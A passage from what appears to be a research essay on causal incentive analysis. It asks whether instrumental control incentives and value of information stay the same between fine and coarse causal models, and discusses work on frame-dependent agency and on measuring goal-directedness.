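| Neither | Anger or anxiety is enough for a click | Utility is D |

In the machine example, a worker earns 1 for starting a machine unless there is an accident. Starting it lowers a guard and spins a blade, and the blade causes an accident if it spins while the guard is up. Resetting the guard alone causes an accident, so the guard has an ICI. Resetting the blade alone, or both together, leaves the pay at 1, so neither the blade nor the pair has one.

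A theorem therefore has to define the incentive on a cluster as a whole, as the earlier result on ICIs does. A cautious reviewer might prefer to flag a cluster whenever any group of its members has an ICI. That rule would flag the notification system, but the reviewer couldn't apply it using only the coarse functions, because they don't distinguish interest from irritation. The graph of the clusters can still help, as long as the modeller draws every arrow the fine graph requires.

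Assuming that effects never cancel exactly would remove many of these cases. If irritation lowered utility by 0.99 instead of 1, the best policy would get 0.11, and resetting the net reaction would lower this to 0.1, so the net reaction would have an ICI. Cases that rely on redundancy can also disappear when the effects are uncertain. If a post made users angry 90% of the time and, independently, anxious 90% of the time, it would get a click 99% of the time, and preventing the anger would lower this to 90%. Anger would then have an ICI even though anxiety often produces the click anyway.

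The simplest assumption of this kind is that every variable on a directed path from the decision to utility has an ICI. Verdicts about models would then match verdicts about graphs, which are easier to compare. But the theorem would not distinguish an incentive worth 0.01 from one worth 1. The assumption may also be false in designed systems, because a developer can deliberately create a cancellation by tuning a penalty until it exactly offsets a reward.

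### Published results in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published theorem appears to meet all these requirements for VoI, VoC and ICIs. The closest results from 2026 are by Jørgensen and colleagues and concern agency. They describe their proposition on ruling out agents at the coarse level as a first example of such a theorem and leave a fuller theory to future work. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* concerns the maps themselves and does not discuss incentives.

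### Are incentives relative to a choice of variables?

A general theorem might be impossible if incentives exist only relative to a chosen set of variables. Kenton and colleagues make a similar claim about variable types, arguing that whether a variable is a decision, a utility or neither depends on what else the model contains. If a modeller leaves out a utility but keeps its direct causes, their method labels those causes as utilities. In the mouse-on-ice example, leaving out the cheese would make it look as though the mouse valued being on the right for its own sake. Leaving out a decision likewise makes its direct effects look like decisions.

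They do not say that incentives are relative in the same way. When they criticize the critic-only diagram, they assume that a diagram can be right or wrong about an actor-critic system's incentives.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that judging each of four defining conditions of agency requires an ultimately arbitrary commitment. The conditions are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The boundary around a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out. For the source of action, the paper relies on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could count as having that temperature as its goal. A fixed rule that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts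 as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They don't discuss whether VoI or control incentives survive a change in a model's level of detail. ICIs do inherit some of this relativity, because an ICI is defined by a decision and a utility, and two models in which those differ can't be expected to have the same ICIs. But if two models have the same decision, utility, observations and X, and meet the other conditions of the earlier result, there must be an ICI on X in both or in neither. The argument therefore supports fixing the agents first, but doesn't show that incentives remain relative afterwards.

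*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Frame-dependence alone doesn't imply this. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but a fixed rule converts it from one frame to another. Fine–coarse agreement would be such a rule for incentives. Abel and colleagues don't offer one for agency, so the objection has more force against their view.

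Another response is to treat differences between models as differences in evidence. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. The maximum score is the natural logarithm of the number of options, so always taking the single best of four options scores 1.39.

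The score therefore depends on both how finely the modeller divides the options and which variables the model includes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures the evidence those variables provide, and that a low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals. They also prove that if some intermediate variables d-separate the decisions from a later target, the system's score for pursuing goals about those variables is at least as high as its score for goals about the target. A theorem about incentives could likewise relate verdicts at different levels without showing that they are the same.

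### Is there a right level of detail?

The best argument for a privileged level is that agreement between fine and coarse models already seems to assume one. If the fine model is the standard for whether a coarse verdict is correct, the most detailed model should be the final standard. But a variable in any fine model might itself be a cluster. "Interest" could consist of curiosity and attention, and each of these could be divided further.

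This regress is less of a problem for ICIs than it seems. Under the conditions of the earlier result, dividing interest into parts does not change the verdict on whether the system has an incentive to influence interest as a whole. A finer model adds verdicts on the parts, so we don't need to find a most detailed model before reaching a verdict on the whole.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some levels are unsuitable. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use variables they know how to measure and set. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Total cholesterol breaks the rule about setting variables when its two components have different effects. The counts of black pixels in the upper and left halves of a grid break the rule about ruling out values. These rules exclude some coarse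 models but leave many others.

The view that the right level depends on the question best explains the disagreement in the notification system. The difference between interest and irritation is enough to analyze whether the system benefits from changing users' overall reaction, but answering a question about irritation itself requires a model that contains it. Kinney's pragmatic account of explanation supports this view, as does the idea that a coarse model can be consistent for one query and not for others. Schmidt and colleagues apply the same principle when they build an abstraction to preserve one chosen property.

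This view's weakness is that a reviewer has to know what to ask. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score may be misleadingly low if a system pursues a variable that nobody thought to measure. Similarly, a reviewer who never considered irritation would have no reason to reject the model that keeps only the difference.

Once modellers have settled the question, they can sometimes test whether a model is detailed enough to answer it. Schmidt and colleagues use games in which an opponent works against the agent, and also calculate the best case, in which the opponent helps. If the opponent's choices stand for the details a coarse model leaves open, the agent's true best expected utility lies between the two results. Suppose this range is 0.8 to 0.9 with an observation and 0.5 to 0.6 without it. The VoI is then between 0.2 and 0.4, so the incentive certainly exists. If the range without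 the observation were instead 0.5 to 0.85, the VoI could be 0, and the modeller would need to add detail before deciding whether the incentive exists.
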